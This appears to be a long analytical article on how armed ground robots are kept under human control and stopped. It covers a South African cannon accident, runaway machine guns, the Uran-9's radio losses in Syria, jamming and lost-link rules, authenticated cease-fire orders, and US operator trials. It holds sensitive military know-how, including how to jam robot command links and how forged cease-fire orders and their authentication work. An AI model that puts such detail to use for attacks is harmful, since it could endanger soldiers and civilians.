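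Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence*, a reference work, thought a mechanical failure more likely. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suggested that a jammed shell had gone off and ignited the other ammunition, which sent the turret spinning. The inquiry also found a mechanical cause, though in a different part. Engelbrecht reported that the army and the police had ruled out software and negligence. The use of manual mode also counts against the software theory, because the computer was not supposed to move the barrels in that mode.

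The negligence finding is harder to accept without the full report. Young told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which block it from turning outside a set arc, had apparently not been in place. They would have stopped the swing and disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, raised a similar point in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, noting that the gun had fixed pins to limit its firing area as well as the pin that broke. By then a new defence minister was in office and the report was still secret. Lekota's spokesman had already said in Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) that the army was unlikely to release all of it. The findings that Lekota announced do not explain how a gun on a training range could point at its neighbours.

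### How a machine gun runs away

The findings also don't explain why the gun fired. The crew was resuming its shoot, so the gun may have fired as ordered while pointing the wrong way. A runaway gun is a different fault, in which the gun keeps firing after the trigger is released.

Many infantry machine guns, including the M249 on SWORDS, fire from an open bolt. Before the first shot, a catch called the sear holds the bolt, a steel block, back against a spring. Pulling the trigger lowers the sear, and the spring drives the bolt forward. The bolt takes a cartridge from the belt, pushes it into the chamber at the rear of the barrel and fires it. Gas from the shot then drives the bolt back, which throws out the empty case and compresses the spring. If the gunner has let go of the trigger by then, the sear rises and catches the bolt. Otherwise the bolt goes forward again and fires another round.

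The gun therefore stops only if the sear catches a heavy, fast-moving part. A worn sear can slip off the bolt, and dirt can keep the sear from rising. Dirt elsewhere in the gun can slow the bolt, so it travels back far enough to pick up another cartridge but not far enough for the sear to catch it. In any of these cases, the gun keeps firing until the ammunition runs out or something jams.

A cook-off looks like a runaway gun but has a different cause. After long firing, the chamber can become hot enough to ignite a cartridge without the trigger or the firing pin. This usually produces a single shot, which may come some time after the gunner has stopped. Open-bolt guns are less prone to cook-offs because the chamber stays empty between bursts and air can cool it. They are still at risk when a jam leaves a live cartridge in a hot barrel. The crew then has to keep the gun pointed in a safe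 direction until it has cooled or they have cleared it.

Armies teach gunners to deal with a runaway gun by keeping it pointed at the target or other safe ground while the assistant breaks the ammunition belt. The gun fires the few rounds still attached and stops. If the belt is already short, the crew can let it run out.

A robot's operator can do only the gunner's part of this. As long as the radio link and the mount work, the operator can hold the gun on the target or turn it towards an empty field, but nobody is there to break the belt. The nearest soldier would have to run up to a firing machine gun, possibly in view of the enemy. Engineers could give the robot a motorised device to cut off the belt. An externally powered gun like Picatinny's prototypes avoids most of the problem because a motor has to work the action for every shot, so stopping the motor stops the gun, except for a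 possible cook-off.

### Which measures would have worked

A cease-fire command sent through software has the same effect as releasing the trigger. It can stop a working gun that is pointing the wrong way, but not a runaway gun. The gun's own safety usually can't stop one either. On a typical open-bolt gun, the safety keeps the trigger from releasing the sear, but in a runaway the bolt is already getting past the sear.

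Cutting the power, as the SWORDS kill switch did, stops a motor that is turning the gun but not a runaway in a gas-operated weapon, which needs no outside power to fire. It can even make a runaway worse, since the operator can no longer steer the gun. If the gun is pointing at an empty hillside, the operator would probably do better to leave the power on and hold the aim until the belt runs out.

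Limiting the ammunition stops a runaway gun whatever the cause, but only after the gun has fired every loaded round. A 50-round belt would have limited SWORDS to four seconds of continuous fire instead of 28. The squad would have to pause often to reload, even with remote reloading as quick as Picatinny's. At Lohatlha a smaller load would have helped little, because no more than 20 explosive shells killed or injured 24 people. The crews could hardly have trained with fewer, since another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each gun in the same exercise two days earlier.

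End-stops would have prevented these deaths if they had held. Stops set 20 degrees to either side would still have let the gun cover a strip more than a kilometre wide at 1,500 metres, which is ample for fixed ground targets. The neighbouring crews, at 90 degrees, would have been well outside the arc. The stops would have worked whether a pin, a motor or the software had failed, and whether or not the gun was firing on purpose. They do have to be stronger than whatever is turning the gun, as the testers who used a rope found.

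### Bursts too short to interrupt

A person waiting for a light to come on needs about a quarter of a second to press a button. Noticing that a gun has begun to swing takes longer, because nobody expects it. Suppose an operator notices after half a second and the order needs another 0.8 seconds to take effect, as in the earlier SWORDS example. The Lohatlha gun would have fired 12 rounds in those 1.3 seconds.

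If the gun fired eight rounds, the burst would have ended before the order took effect. If it fired 15 to 20, a perfect order would have prevented the last three to eight, but the earlier shells could already have hit several crews. A squad leader who had to radio a distant operator, as in the farmhouse example, would have been too late in either case.

A cease-fire order can prevent only the rounds that have not yet been fired when it takes effect. If the whole burst is over before people can notice it, the order prevents none of the rounds, even with a faster radio or a better kill switch. Only a safeguard already in place when the burst begins can help, such as an end-stop or a sensor that cuts the firing signal as soon as the barrel leaves its permitted arc. The sensor needs no human reaction, but unlike the end-stop, it works only if the gun stops firing when the signal is cut.

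Fixing the arc is easier on a firing range than on a moving robot. An anti-aircraft gun in combat may need to turn in any direction, and a ground robot turns its whole body. The limits on the SWORDS mount were relative to the chassis, so the permitted arc turned with the robot when it pivoted on its tracks. Stops therefore suit a robot that guards a gate from behind sandbags much better than one that travels with infantry. In the farmhouse example, stops could prevent the gun from pointing at the squad while the robot stays still, but they no longer protect the soldiers once the squad advances on the house, because the house has to be inside the arc for the robot to shoot at it.

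## Uran-9 in Syria: when the order does not arrive

End-stops and short ammunition belts suit a robot on guard, but operators rely mostly on radio to stop one that moves with infantry. Russian forces learned how easily the radio can fail when they tried out the Uran-9, an armed robot, in Syria.

The Uran-9 looks like a small tank. According to Army Technology's *Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle*, it is 5.1 metres long and weighs about 10 tonnes. Its turret carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, four anti-tank missiles and six launchers for incendiary rockets. Four of the robots share a command station on a six-wheeled truck, from which an operator can supposedly control a robot 3 km away. In autonomous mode, the robot follows a programmed route, avoids obstacles, and detects and tracks targets.

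### Nineteen losses of control

StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) reports that two Uran-9s went to Syria in 2016, while Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) puts their arrival in May 2017. Andrei Anisimov of the Russian defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarises his findings, and the blog btvtinfo (2019) translates what appear to be his slides.

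Among low-rise buildings, operators could keep steady control of the Uran-9 over an average of only 300 to 500 metres. The planned range was 3 km, or 6 km for a team of robots, according to Bendett (2018) in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*. Army Recognition gives a range of 33 to 54 metres, which is probably a mistake. Since 300 to 500 metres is 328 to 547 yards, somebody may have converted the figures to yards and misplaced the decimal point.

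Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Together the 19 losses lasted at most 3 hours and 17 minutes. The published findings do not include how long the robots operated, so they are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

The cannon had six "delays" and one complete failure. The delays were probably jams, because Russian gunners use the same word for a delay and a stoppage. The translated slides also list eight faults in the missiles' launch circuits and two failures of the thermal sight. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) cites an analyst at BAE Systems, a British arms company, who described "significant delays" after operators gave fire commands. That would be a different fault, and a slow link would delay a cease-fire order as much as a fire order. The cannon fires about five shells a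 second, so each second of lag would mean about five more shells fired. StrategyPage blames an encrypted link with too little bandwidth but gives no source, and the analyst may simply have been working from a translation of Anisimov's word for the cannon's faults.

Anisimov reported that the robot could fire only when stationary because neither its weapons nor its sights were stabilised. Army Technology describes the cannon as stabilised, perhaps based on the sales material. Bendett noticed that in a Russian test video the vehicle fired its machine gun while moving but its cannon only when stopped. It could evidently shoot on the move, but not accurately enough to be much use.

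The short control range also defeated much of the purpose of using a robot. If a Uran-9 is fighting an enemy 1 km ahead, an operator 400 metres behind it is only 1.4 km from that enemy, within range of many anti-tank missiles.

None of these accounts explains what "loss of control" meant, as the website Task & Purpose pointed out at the time. Overt Defense mentions "system shutdowns" beyond 300 to 500 metres, which would mean the robot stopped. Kohanets's *From Hype to Humiliation* lists "limited autonomous capabilities if signal lost" without describing them. No source reports that a Uran-9 fired while out of control. Operators lost contact with a vehicle carrying a 30 mm cannon for as long as 90 minutes, however, and the public record does not show what rule governed the cannon during that time.

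### The maker's reply

An unnamed industry source told Jane's, a defence publisher, that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance" in Syria. C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to Be Upgraded* reported the same source as saying that engineers were now working on its range, response time and data bandwidth, which suggests that the link had not performed well.

*Uran-9 Combat Robots began to enter into service in the Armed Forces* (Army Guide, 2019) reports that the head of Kalashnikov, the arms company behind the Uran-9, said in January 2019 that the robot had begun to enter service. But Cranny-Evans (2021) reported that General Oleg Salyukov, the head of Russia's ground forces, still expected the army to accept it during 2022, with large trials to decide how many to buy. Perhaps the first vehicles went to units for testing. The state news agency TASS (2021) reported that Uran-9s fired at targets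 3 to 5 km away at an exercise in September 2021. Those distances are from gun to target, so they do not show that anyone had fixed the radio.

Planners also intended a less demanding job for the Uran-9 in the exercise. According to Mönch's *Russia Plans Employment of URAN-9* (2021), the robots were to guard warehouses, communication centres and command posts in the rear, where an operator can stay close. SWORDS had ended up in much the same role. Kohanets found no verified combat use of the Uran-9 in Ukraine.

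### Why radio fails near the ground

At the frequencies that carry video, radio waves travel in roughly straight lines, and a house or a hill blocks most of the signal. Some of it bends over rooftops or bounces off walls, so a robot can lose or regain the signal by driving a few metres. This could easily explain the 17 short losses in Syria. The two long ones may have had another cause, such as a software fault or a robot stuck in a dead spot.

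Suppose a robot's antenna is 2.5 metres above the ground and a house 7 metres high stands 50 metres away, between the robot and its operator. A straight line from the antenna that just clears the roof rises 9 centimetres per metre. To have a line of sight to the robot, an operator 500 metres from it would need an antenna nearly 48 metres up, and an operator 3 km away would need one more than 270 metres up. An aerial drone above the rooftops usually has a clear path to its operator, so a radio that works well on a drone can work badly on a robot in the street.

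Low antennas reduce radio range even on flat, open ground. Part of the signal reflects off the ground and, over long distances, largely cancels the part that travels directly. Received power then falls with roughly the fourth power of distance instead of the square. When a robot moves from 500 metres to 3 km away, six times as far, its signal becomes about 1,300 times weaker near the ground but only 36 times weaker high in the air.

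An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on its frequencies, which works if the noise drowns out the signal at the receiver. The receiver for commands is on the robot, which is often much closer to the enemy than to its operator. If the jammer is 300 metres from the robot, the operator is 3 km away and both transmit with equal power, the noise reaches the robot between 100 and 10,000 times stronger than the command, depending on the terrain. The robot's video goes the other way, to a receiver far from the jammer, so the operator could see on the screen that the robot is firing and be unable to stop it.

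Ukrainian soldiers have had the same problems. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* quotes a staff officer who found that robots needed much more planning for communications and terrain than soldiers did. A sergeant in the same brigade said jamming affects ground robots much as it affects small aerial attack drones, but that the details were classified.

### Satellites, relay drones and cable

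A satellite terminal needs a view of the sky but not a line of sight to the operator, so houses and hills interfere less and distance hardly matters. Starlink's satellites also orbit low enough to avoid most of the delay that Shay described. But the robot then depends on whoever runs the satellites, who can cut more links at once than any jammer at the front could. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026), most Russian units lost access to Starlink in February 2026 and had to go back to radio.

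Russian units now set up chains of signal repeaters and send small Mavic drones along with their ground robots. A relay drone 100 metres up has a clear view of the robot over the 7-metre roof from as far as a kilometre away, so the house no longer blocks the signal. But the drone has to stay in the air, and the enemy can shoot it down or jam it.

A fibre-optic cable gives off no radio signal for an enemy to jam, and the enemy would have to reach the cable itself to insert a false message. But a cable can break, and Allik (2021) warned in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* that a wire can also become entangled. A robot that loses radio contact behind a wall may recover it by moving, whereas one with a broken cable stays out of contact unless it has a second link. What the robot does after losing contact therefore matters at least as much with cable as with radio.

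Some Russian operators have gone back to sitting on the vehicle and driving it themselves. Ukrainska Pravda found that Russian forces mostly keep their ground robots in rear areas. According to one internal document, each robot travelled an average of 3 km per week. *One Robot Detonates, Another Fires Grenades* (Axe, 2025) relayed a Russian account of an exception, an assault in which a robot with a grenade launcher attacked Ukrainian positions, but no footage of it was public.

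### What the robot does next

Since no link is certain, somebody has to decide in advance what an armed robot does when it loses contact. It can make its gun safe, much as SWORDS did when heartbeat messages stopped, and then halt, drive back the way it came, or go to the position it was ordered to hold and wait there. It can also finish the task the operator has already ordered, or carry on choosing targets by itself.

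Two scenarios show the drawbacks of each of these. In one, friendly soldiers cross in front of the gun while it fires at a house beyond them. In the other, an enemy jams the link to silence the gun.

| On losing contact, the robot | Friendly soldiers in front of the gun | An enemy jams to silence it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes safe and halts | It cannot shoot them, but they lose their covering fire | The gun is silent and the robot is an easy target |
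| Goes safe and returns | They lose covering fire, and anyone behind the robot is in its way | The enemy drives it off, though it may regain contact on the way |
| Goes safe and holds its position | They lose covering fire | The gun is silent, but the robot is in place if contact returns |
| Finishes the ordered task | They keep covering fire, but it may hit them if the plan changes | The gun fires until the task ends |
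| Goes on selecting targets | It may take them for the enemy | The gun keeps firing, and no cease-fire order can reach it |

Aerial drones are commonly set to return when they lose their signal, and makers of jammers count on this. *Russian Robotics*, a study of Russian military writing, describes Ataka-DBS, a system with a range of 1 km that cuts a drone's control and navigation signals so that the drone flies home or lands. A ground robot can get out of the jammer's range by retreating, but it has to find its way back through mud and rubble, and possibly past its own side's soldiers.

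Finishing the task seems a sensible compromise, but how well it works depends on how precisely the operator defined the task. Suppose the squad expects to take 30 seconds to cross 90 metres to a house, and the operator orders 30 seconds of fire at an upstairs window. The link fails after ten seconds. If the gun goes safe, the squad still has 60 metres to run with nothing keeping the enemy down. Finishing the task would cover them the whole way. But if they run a little faster and reach the house after 26 seconds, the gun will keep firing for four more seconds and, at ten rounds a second, put another 40 rounds into the building they are about to enter.

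### Who can silence the gun

If the gun goes safe whenever the link fails, the enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. He can wait until the squad is in the middle of the field, so even a link that rarely fails in training may fail when the squad most needs it. A commander who expects this will keep a human machine gun team ready, and the robot then adds little. Jamming is risky for the enemy because the jammer has to keep transmitting, which gives away its position, but he may need only 20 seconds.

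If the gun keeps firing after the link is lost, the operator cannot stop it when a civilian walks into its path or the squad changes its route. The enemy can exploit this by jamming the link once the squad is close to the house, so that no order to lift fire gets through. But many links are lost without any enemy involvement. The published findings from Syria attribute the failures to range and buildings and do not mention a jammer. If most failures in Syria had no enemy involvement, a rule that kept the gun firing would usually have put people at risk without defeating any jamming.

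Soldiers already use weapons they cannot recall, such as a mortar shell, which may fly for half a minute while its crew can do nothing if a civilian appears. The person who ordered it chose the target and accepted the delay, and the order causes only one impact. There is a reasonable case for putting similar limits on a robot's fire order, such as firing at one window for at most 20 seconds and 60 rounds. The gun goes safe when it reaches either the time limit or the round limit. The squad leader could agree to this before crossing open ground and refuse it for a robot guarding a gate, where failing to fire usually does less harm.

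The same case is much harder to make for a robot that keeps selecting targets after the link fails. Nobody chose the people it then shoots at, and Anisimov listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems of such machines. US policy on semi-autonomous weapons makes this distinction and rules out new targets when communications fail.

A second link could ease the dilemma. If the squad leader carried a stop handset, like the separate kill switch on SWORDS, the gun could keep firing after it lost contact with the distant operator and go safe only if it also lost the handset's signal. In the farmhouse example, the handset would be 150 metres from the robot, so its signal would arrive at least four times stronger than that of an equally powerful jammer 300 metres away. A more powerful jammer could still block both links, so the dilemma would still arise, but less often.

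### The forged cease-fire order

An enemy who understands the link can try to send a false cease-fire order. This is harder to notice than jamming, which fills the band with noise that a receiver can detect. A false message may last a few thousandths of a second, and the operator may think the gun has broken down. *Russian Robotics* cites a Russian analyst's concern that drones could help an enemy discover command frequencies and insert false beacons. It also cites P. A. Dul'nev, a Russian military writer who wanted robots to resist "unsanctioned software effects" from an enemy.

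In a human squad, any soldier may call a cease-fire, which works because the people within earshot are mostly on the same side and know each other's voices. A robot's radio receiver picks up anyone transmitting on its frequency, so the robot has to authenticate each order by checking that it came from a console with permission to give it.

In a common method of authenticating orders, the console and the robot share a secret key. The console uses a mathematical function to compute a short tag from the order, a running number and the key. It then sends the order, the number and the tag. The robot does the same calculation and obeys only if the tags match and the number is higher than the last one it accepted. Without the running number, the enemy could record a genuine cease-fire order and play it back the next day, even without being able to read it. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible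 values, so an enemy sending 100 guesses a second would need about eight months on average to hit the right one.

Authentication can also block a genuine order. If a soldier loads yesterday's key, or a replacement console starts from the wrong number, the robot will reject a real cease-fire order. Authentication also doesn't verify who is holding the console, so an enemy who captures a working one can send valid orders until somebody cancels its key.

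The value of a forged cease-fire order to an enemy depends on what the gun does when it loses contact with its operator. If it stops firing, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link with noise, and forging the order adds little except secrecy. Authentication then mainly protects against forged orders to fire. If the gun keeps firing without contact, jamming won't stop it, so a forged cease-fire order becomes far more valuable. Its designers would then have to protect cease-fire orders as carefully as orders to fire.

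### The push towards autonomy

Each time the link fails, engineers have a reason to let the machine do more by itself. According to Bendett, Anisimov thought unmanned systems would be unable to take part effectively in combat for another 10 to 15 years, until 2028 at the earliest. He wanted more secure links, but also vehicles that could find their own way without satellite navigation. Allik went further in 2021, predicting that Russia might hand more "kill authority" to machines than its own theorists suggested, because of poor communications in cities, its disregard for civilian casualties and its desire for faster operations.

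Russia's ground robots show little sign of this yet. The remedies Ukrainska Pravda describes are repeaters, escort drones, cables and drivers, all of which keep a person in control. That may be because the software is not good enough, and the same pressure will remain when it improves.

Engineers can give a robot considerable autonomy without letting it choose targets. A robot that can drive itself out of a dead spot and reconnect has fewer and shorter losses of control, and its gun can stay on safe while it moves. Ukraine's Vatag, a heavy robot that can carry more than two tonnes, may be a step toward this. *Ukraine unveils VATAG* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that it can navigate without GPS. In *Vatag heavy UGV makes debut in Kyiv*, Santos (2025) reports seeing it on display with a 25 mm cannon and relays the maker's claim of "autonomous behavioural decision-making". The phrase could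 mean anything from steering round a crater to opening fire, and a buyer would need to know which of these the vehicle keeps doing when the link fails.

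## US trials: where the robot's operator sits in the squad

Since SWORDS, US forces have tried putting the robot's operator beside the fire team with a case of electronics, inside the team with a computer on the vest, in a second vehicle, and in a specialist platoon. The choice affects how quickly the operator can respond to a shout of "Cease fire" and how many soldiers the squad has left to fight with rifles.

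### The operator in the fire team

In the late 2000s, a joint Army and Marine Corps robotics office demonstrated two armed robots working with an assault fire team at Fort Benning, Georgia. One was MAARS, the successor to SWORDS. Its controller filled a hard plastic case too heavy to wear in an assault, so one team member had to stay behind to operate it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Man-Wearable Control Units for Military Robotics* describes two problems with this. The operator was alone, possibly in danger, and could not help the others. The others also had to relay their instructions for the robot, and the message could change on the way.

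The Marine Corps' Gladiator, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, had a control unit that a member of the fire team wore on a vest. A wearable controller lets the operator stay with the team, see the ground around the robot, hear the others directly and do other work when the robot is idle. In the farmhouse example, an operator lying beside the squad leader would hear a shout lasting perhaps half a second instead of a radio call lasting a second and a half. This would cut the stop time from 2.75 seconds to 1.75, and the robot would fire ten fewer rounds.

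Rick Davis, who wrote the article, worked for Quantum3D, which sold a wearable computer for this purpose. He gives no times or scores for either robot. He argues that a remote operator is less qualified than a soldier on the ground to decide when to shoot. His example doesn't support this, because the MAARS operator came from the same fire team, presumably had the same training, and was handicapped mainly by the view.

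Davis admits that wearing the controller has drawbacks. The operator is closer to the enemy, has to look at a screen, and needs protection while doing so. If one soldier in a fire team of four is driving the robot and another is guarding the driver, only two are free to fight. The operator also has to carry the controller. Davis wanted it to weigh no more than a couple of pounds, whereas the SWORDS console weighed 30.

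### Wingman: the operator in another vehicle

A vehicle can carry large screens and heavy radios that would tire a soldier on foot. In the Army's Wingman programme, a crew of five in one Humvee controlled a single armed robotic Humvee from up to about 1 km away. One drove the crew's Humvee, and another searched for targets with a long-range sight and measured their distance with a laser. The vehicle commander identified each target on a screen and authorised the shooting, the robot's gunner aimed and pulled the trigger, and the robotic vehicle operator drove the robot. Only the gunner could turn the gun, but the commander could watch the same video, so Wingman partly kept the assistant gunner's role as a second observer.

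*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes the first week in which ordinary troops operated the system, in October 2018. One crew had four soldiers and the other had four Marines, and an engineer drove the control vehicle for both. The crews trained in a classroom and in a simulator that ran the vehicles' own software. They then completed up to seven target engagements per run on a range at Fort Benning, first without ammunition and later with blanks or live rounds.

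The real robot was less capable than the simulated one. In the simulator, the gun could swing by itself to a target the sight operator had marked. Engineers left that function off on the range, so the gunner had to aim by hand. A safety rule also prohibited live firing on the move, and engineers chocked the robot's wheels whenever its gun was loaded.

On the last day, each crew did one run without ammunition and one with live rounds, each worth up to 700 points. The soldiers scored 677 without ammunition and 563 with live rounds, and the Marines scored 579 and 327. The runs without ammunition were probably easier, because the commander decided when a target counted as hit. Even so, the live runs exposed faults in the gun that might not appear in a simulator or with an empty weapon.

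Nobody reported having too much information, and the crews asked for more. The robot's driver often had too little to do. The commander, gunner and driver each had a display with a common map, but the sight operator had none and sometimes had to go back inside the vehicle for directions. The commander had to go through several menus to label a target as friendly or hostile, and the crews wanted the sight operator to be able to do it. In one engagement, the Marine commander had the robot move to a spot where the gun could not turn far enough left to reach the target.

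Crew members said that losing the connection damaged their trust in the robot, and they felt unsafe with a weapon they found unreliable. When the link dropped, the screen showed only that communications were down. The robot's software could follow preset rules for a lost link, but the Wingman team was not using them.

The trouble with control arose partly because soldiers disarm a gun between targets, a good habit that the designers had not expected. If the gunner disarmed the weapon and then squeezed the palm switch on the handle, the gun entered a surveillance mode, which raised the barrel but kept the camera level. Switching between armed and disarmed therefore moved both the barrel and the camera, and the gunner had to find the target again. To reach the arming switch, the gunner also had to use a second hand or let go of the joystick. A crew scored on speed could easily stop disarming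 the gun. The engineers turned off surveillance mode on the robot.

Three faults involved stopping. On 23 October, the soldiers had trouble regaining control of the gun after an emergency stop. Two days later, their gun fired at too high an angle and the engagement ended in a cease-fire. The same day, the Marines' gun kept firing after the gunner released a switch listed in the log as the "safety" switch. Schaefer and colleagues don't give the cause or the number of extra rounds. The cause may have been a runaway gun, a slow link, or a switch that didn't do what the gunner expected.

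Eight people in one week are too few to show how a typical crew would perform, and they were giving their opinions to the system's developers. A newer Army study used more soldiers but no real weapons. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with a control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and small drones, fighting a human-controlled enemy. They adapted quickly, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This fits the Wingman crews' comments about information but does not address their fear of the gun.

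### A platoon of operators

General James Rainey, then head of the command that plans the Army's future equipment, described a trial at Fort Moore in which 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles attacked a building across open ground. According to Military Times, some robots laid a smoke screen, while others with tethered drones jammed enemy signals and extended the soldiers' network. Small drones placed camera robots on rooftops and flew through windows to map the interior, and four-legged robots went in to look for hazards and enemy troops. Rainey did not say how the attack would have gone without robots, and none of the tasks he listed was firing a machine gun.

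The experimental infantry company that carried it out also built a platoon around armed robots. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes its 18 infantry soldiers: four in the headquarters, five in an air section with drones, and nine in a ground section. The ground section had three robots called ORIGINs, each normally carrying a machine gun. Each ORIGIN had an operator and a team leader who also served as its gunner. The other three soldiers in the ground section were its leader and two operators of four-legged scouting robots.

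In an attack, the ORIGINs went ahead of the infantry to meet the enemy first. The section leader directed their guns much as a weapons squad leader directs machine guns, setting the rate of fire and keeping the objective under continuous fire. When a rifle platoon had to clear a building, the operators of the four-legged robots were lent out with their machines. They moved with the platoon's lead squad and told the soldiers what was behind a wall or up a staircase.

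Soldiers became proficient with the equipment in about a week and mastered it in about two, but working with ordinary infantry was harder. Riflemen behind the robots often started shooting too early, before the robots had drawn the enemy's fire. Leaders can control this with the same fire restrictions they use in any squad, provided everyone knows where the robots are. The radios also needed careful planning so that drones, robots and soldiers did not jam one another, because friendly interference can block a cease-fire order just as an enemy jammer can. A relay drone extended the ground robots' range.

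Timothy Young commanded the company, so he had an interest in its success. Still, he and Winstead write that much work remained on the robots' durability, power and remote control. They report that the robots drew fire away from soldiers, but give no casualty figures for a comparable platoon without robots. They also do not say who could order an ORIGIN to cease fire.

### The platoon due in fiscal 2027

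In March 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army planned to field its first human-machine platoons by 2027. Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* put the first one in fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027).

Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* describes three overlapping stages of development. In the first, up to fiscal 2027, the robots would scout and help conceal a unit's position. They would need more operators than later versions, and the operators would have to stay closer. From fiscal 2027 to 2029, developers would add enough autonomy for the robots to attack and give covering fire with fewer people. More ambitious attacks would follow by fiscal 2030. The Army may therefore learn little from the first platoon about robots that fire in support of a squad, even if the platoon arrives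 on time.

The plan seems to have continued under another name. HigherGov's *Robotics Development*, a summary of the Army's fiscal 2026 budget request, describes an "Autonomy Formation" for armoured and infantry units whose first stage covers security and reconnaissance. The Army requested $35.1 million for the budget line that contains it, up from $13 million the year before. Defense Daily's *AV Tapped As Lead Software Integrator For Army's Human-Machine Integrated Formation Effort* reports that the Army chose AeroVironment, a drone manufacturer, to supply the planning and control software. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) reports that the base started a three-week course in February 2026 for leaders heading to units likely to receive robotic formations.

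In October 2026, the Army announced a new command for autonomous systems and set fiscal 2028 as the deadline for fielding its priority systems. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) lists the units that the Army will test at corps level, including an armoured reconnaissance company and a breaching company. The October reports from MeriTalk and Military Times do not mention the fiscal 2027 platoon. The Army does not appear to have announced that it has delivered or cancelled the platoon, and it has until September 2027 to deliver it. The platoon may be on schedule, or the Army may have absorbed it into the larger plan for companies.

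### A squad made of robots

In all these trials, robots joined units of soldiers, but *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) considers a squad made up entirely of robots. In its example, a platoon that has cleared a three-storey building leaves three to five small robots and five to ten fixed sensors to hold it, instead of the usual squad of soldiers. One soldier controls them while moving on with the platoon. The robots mainly watch for intruders, and the survey says little about arming them. Much of the research it draws on dates from 2009 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to what robots can now see, but its reasons why commanding robots differs from commanding soldiers are less dated.

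A leader can tell a soldier to watch the shed in the back, but a robot can't follow that order until the shed is on the map it builds of the place. Robots also need more exact orders than soldiers, who can work out much of the detail from the purpose of the mission. The leader can give each robot its tasks individually and adjust the timing, or choose a prepared plan, like a play in American football, and fill in the details.

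Even an exact order can produce behaviour that a human leader does not expect. In one scheme, two robots decide which of them will patrol a stairwell by each calculating a score, and the robot with the lower score goes. They need no central controller, but the leader may find it hard to predict which robot will be on the stairs.

Robots also have advantages. Young and Kott point out that a commander can change the rules for using force, or give new tasks, much faster and more often than would be acceptable with soldiers. A robot squad can also sacrifice one of its robots to draw fire from a hidden enemy. But new orders only reach robots the commander can communicate with, and communication inside buildings is unreliable.

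This would matter a great deal if the robots were armed. Suppose five of them are firing from different rooms, and each is in radio contact 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five receive a cease-fire order at once is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A soldier who misses a shouted order will usually notice that everyone else has stopped. Robots could also stop when the others stop, or pass the order on to one another, but only if engineers built in that ability.

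Young and Kott also cite experiments in which the robots needed a dedicated, trained soldier, whom some called a "Robotic NCO" (a non-commissioned officer, such as a sergeant). This requirement doesn't fit well with their example, in which the controller also fights with the platoon.

### Three places for the operator

These trials suggest three ways to attach an armed robot to a squad. The operator can be a member of the squad, as with Gladiator. The robots and their operators can form their own section, as in the experimental platoon. Or a distant crew can support whichever squad needs it. None of the US trials described here tested this last arrangement, though the Wingman crew's division of labour would suit it, and Ukrainian crews already work at a distance in wartime.

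The accounts of the trials contain more detail about who could order fire than about who could stop it, so the table combines practice in the trials with the Army's ordinary rule that any soldier may call a cease-fire.

| | Operator inside the squad | Robot section at platoon level | Distant crew lent to the squad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may order fire | The squad leader or a fire team leader | The section leader, following the platoon leader's plan | The crew's commander, when the squad leader asks for it |
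| Who may order cease-fire | Anyone in the squad | Anyone, but the order has to reach the section | Anyone, but only people with a link to the crew can deliver it |
| How a soldier beside the robot stops it | Shouts or signals to the operator | Tells a leader, who radios the section | Tells a leader, who radios the crew, or uses a stop handset |
| Riflemen the squad loses | One or two of nine, and sometimes a guard | None directly, but the ground section takes nine soldiers from elsewhere | None directly, but the crew takes four or five soldiers from elsewhere |

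Putting the operator in the squad gives the shortest path for a cease-fire order, but it also takes the most from the squad. With one person driving and another shooting, as on the ORIGIN, the squad gives up two of its nine soldiers. If one person does both jobs, the squad keeps a rifleman but loses the second observer. The squad also has to carry on if the operator is hit. Wingman crews had a similar worry and wanted to be able to move the gunner's controls to another seat in case of a casualty.

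A section at platoon level can practise together and keep its guns coordinated. If the section leader is near the platoon leader, a cease-fire order may need only one radio call from the squad. But the section leader is thinking about the whole attack and may be following three guns at once, so the squad has to specify which gun must stop. Stopping all three is faster and safer for anyone in the line of fire, but it takes covering fire away from soldiers elsewhere.

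The distant crew is safest from the enemy and can serve several squads in a day, but it is also the least likely to know the squad's plan or recognise its members on a screen. It makes sense to require both the squad leader and the crew's commander to agree before the gun fires, because the squad leader knows where the soldiers are going and the commander has the gun camera. Requiring both to agree before the gun stops firing would be dangerous, because either could be the first to see a reason to stop.

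### Who may stop a shared robot

Young and Kott describe research on letting several people on a network take control of the same robot, so that the unit that owns it, the person who commands it and the unit that uses it can all be different. If the robot is armed, confusion over who controls it could leave one squad relying on its fire while another walks into it. If it carries only a camera, the worst result is usually a missed picture.

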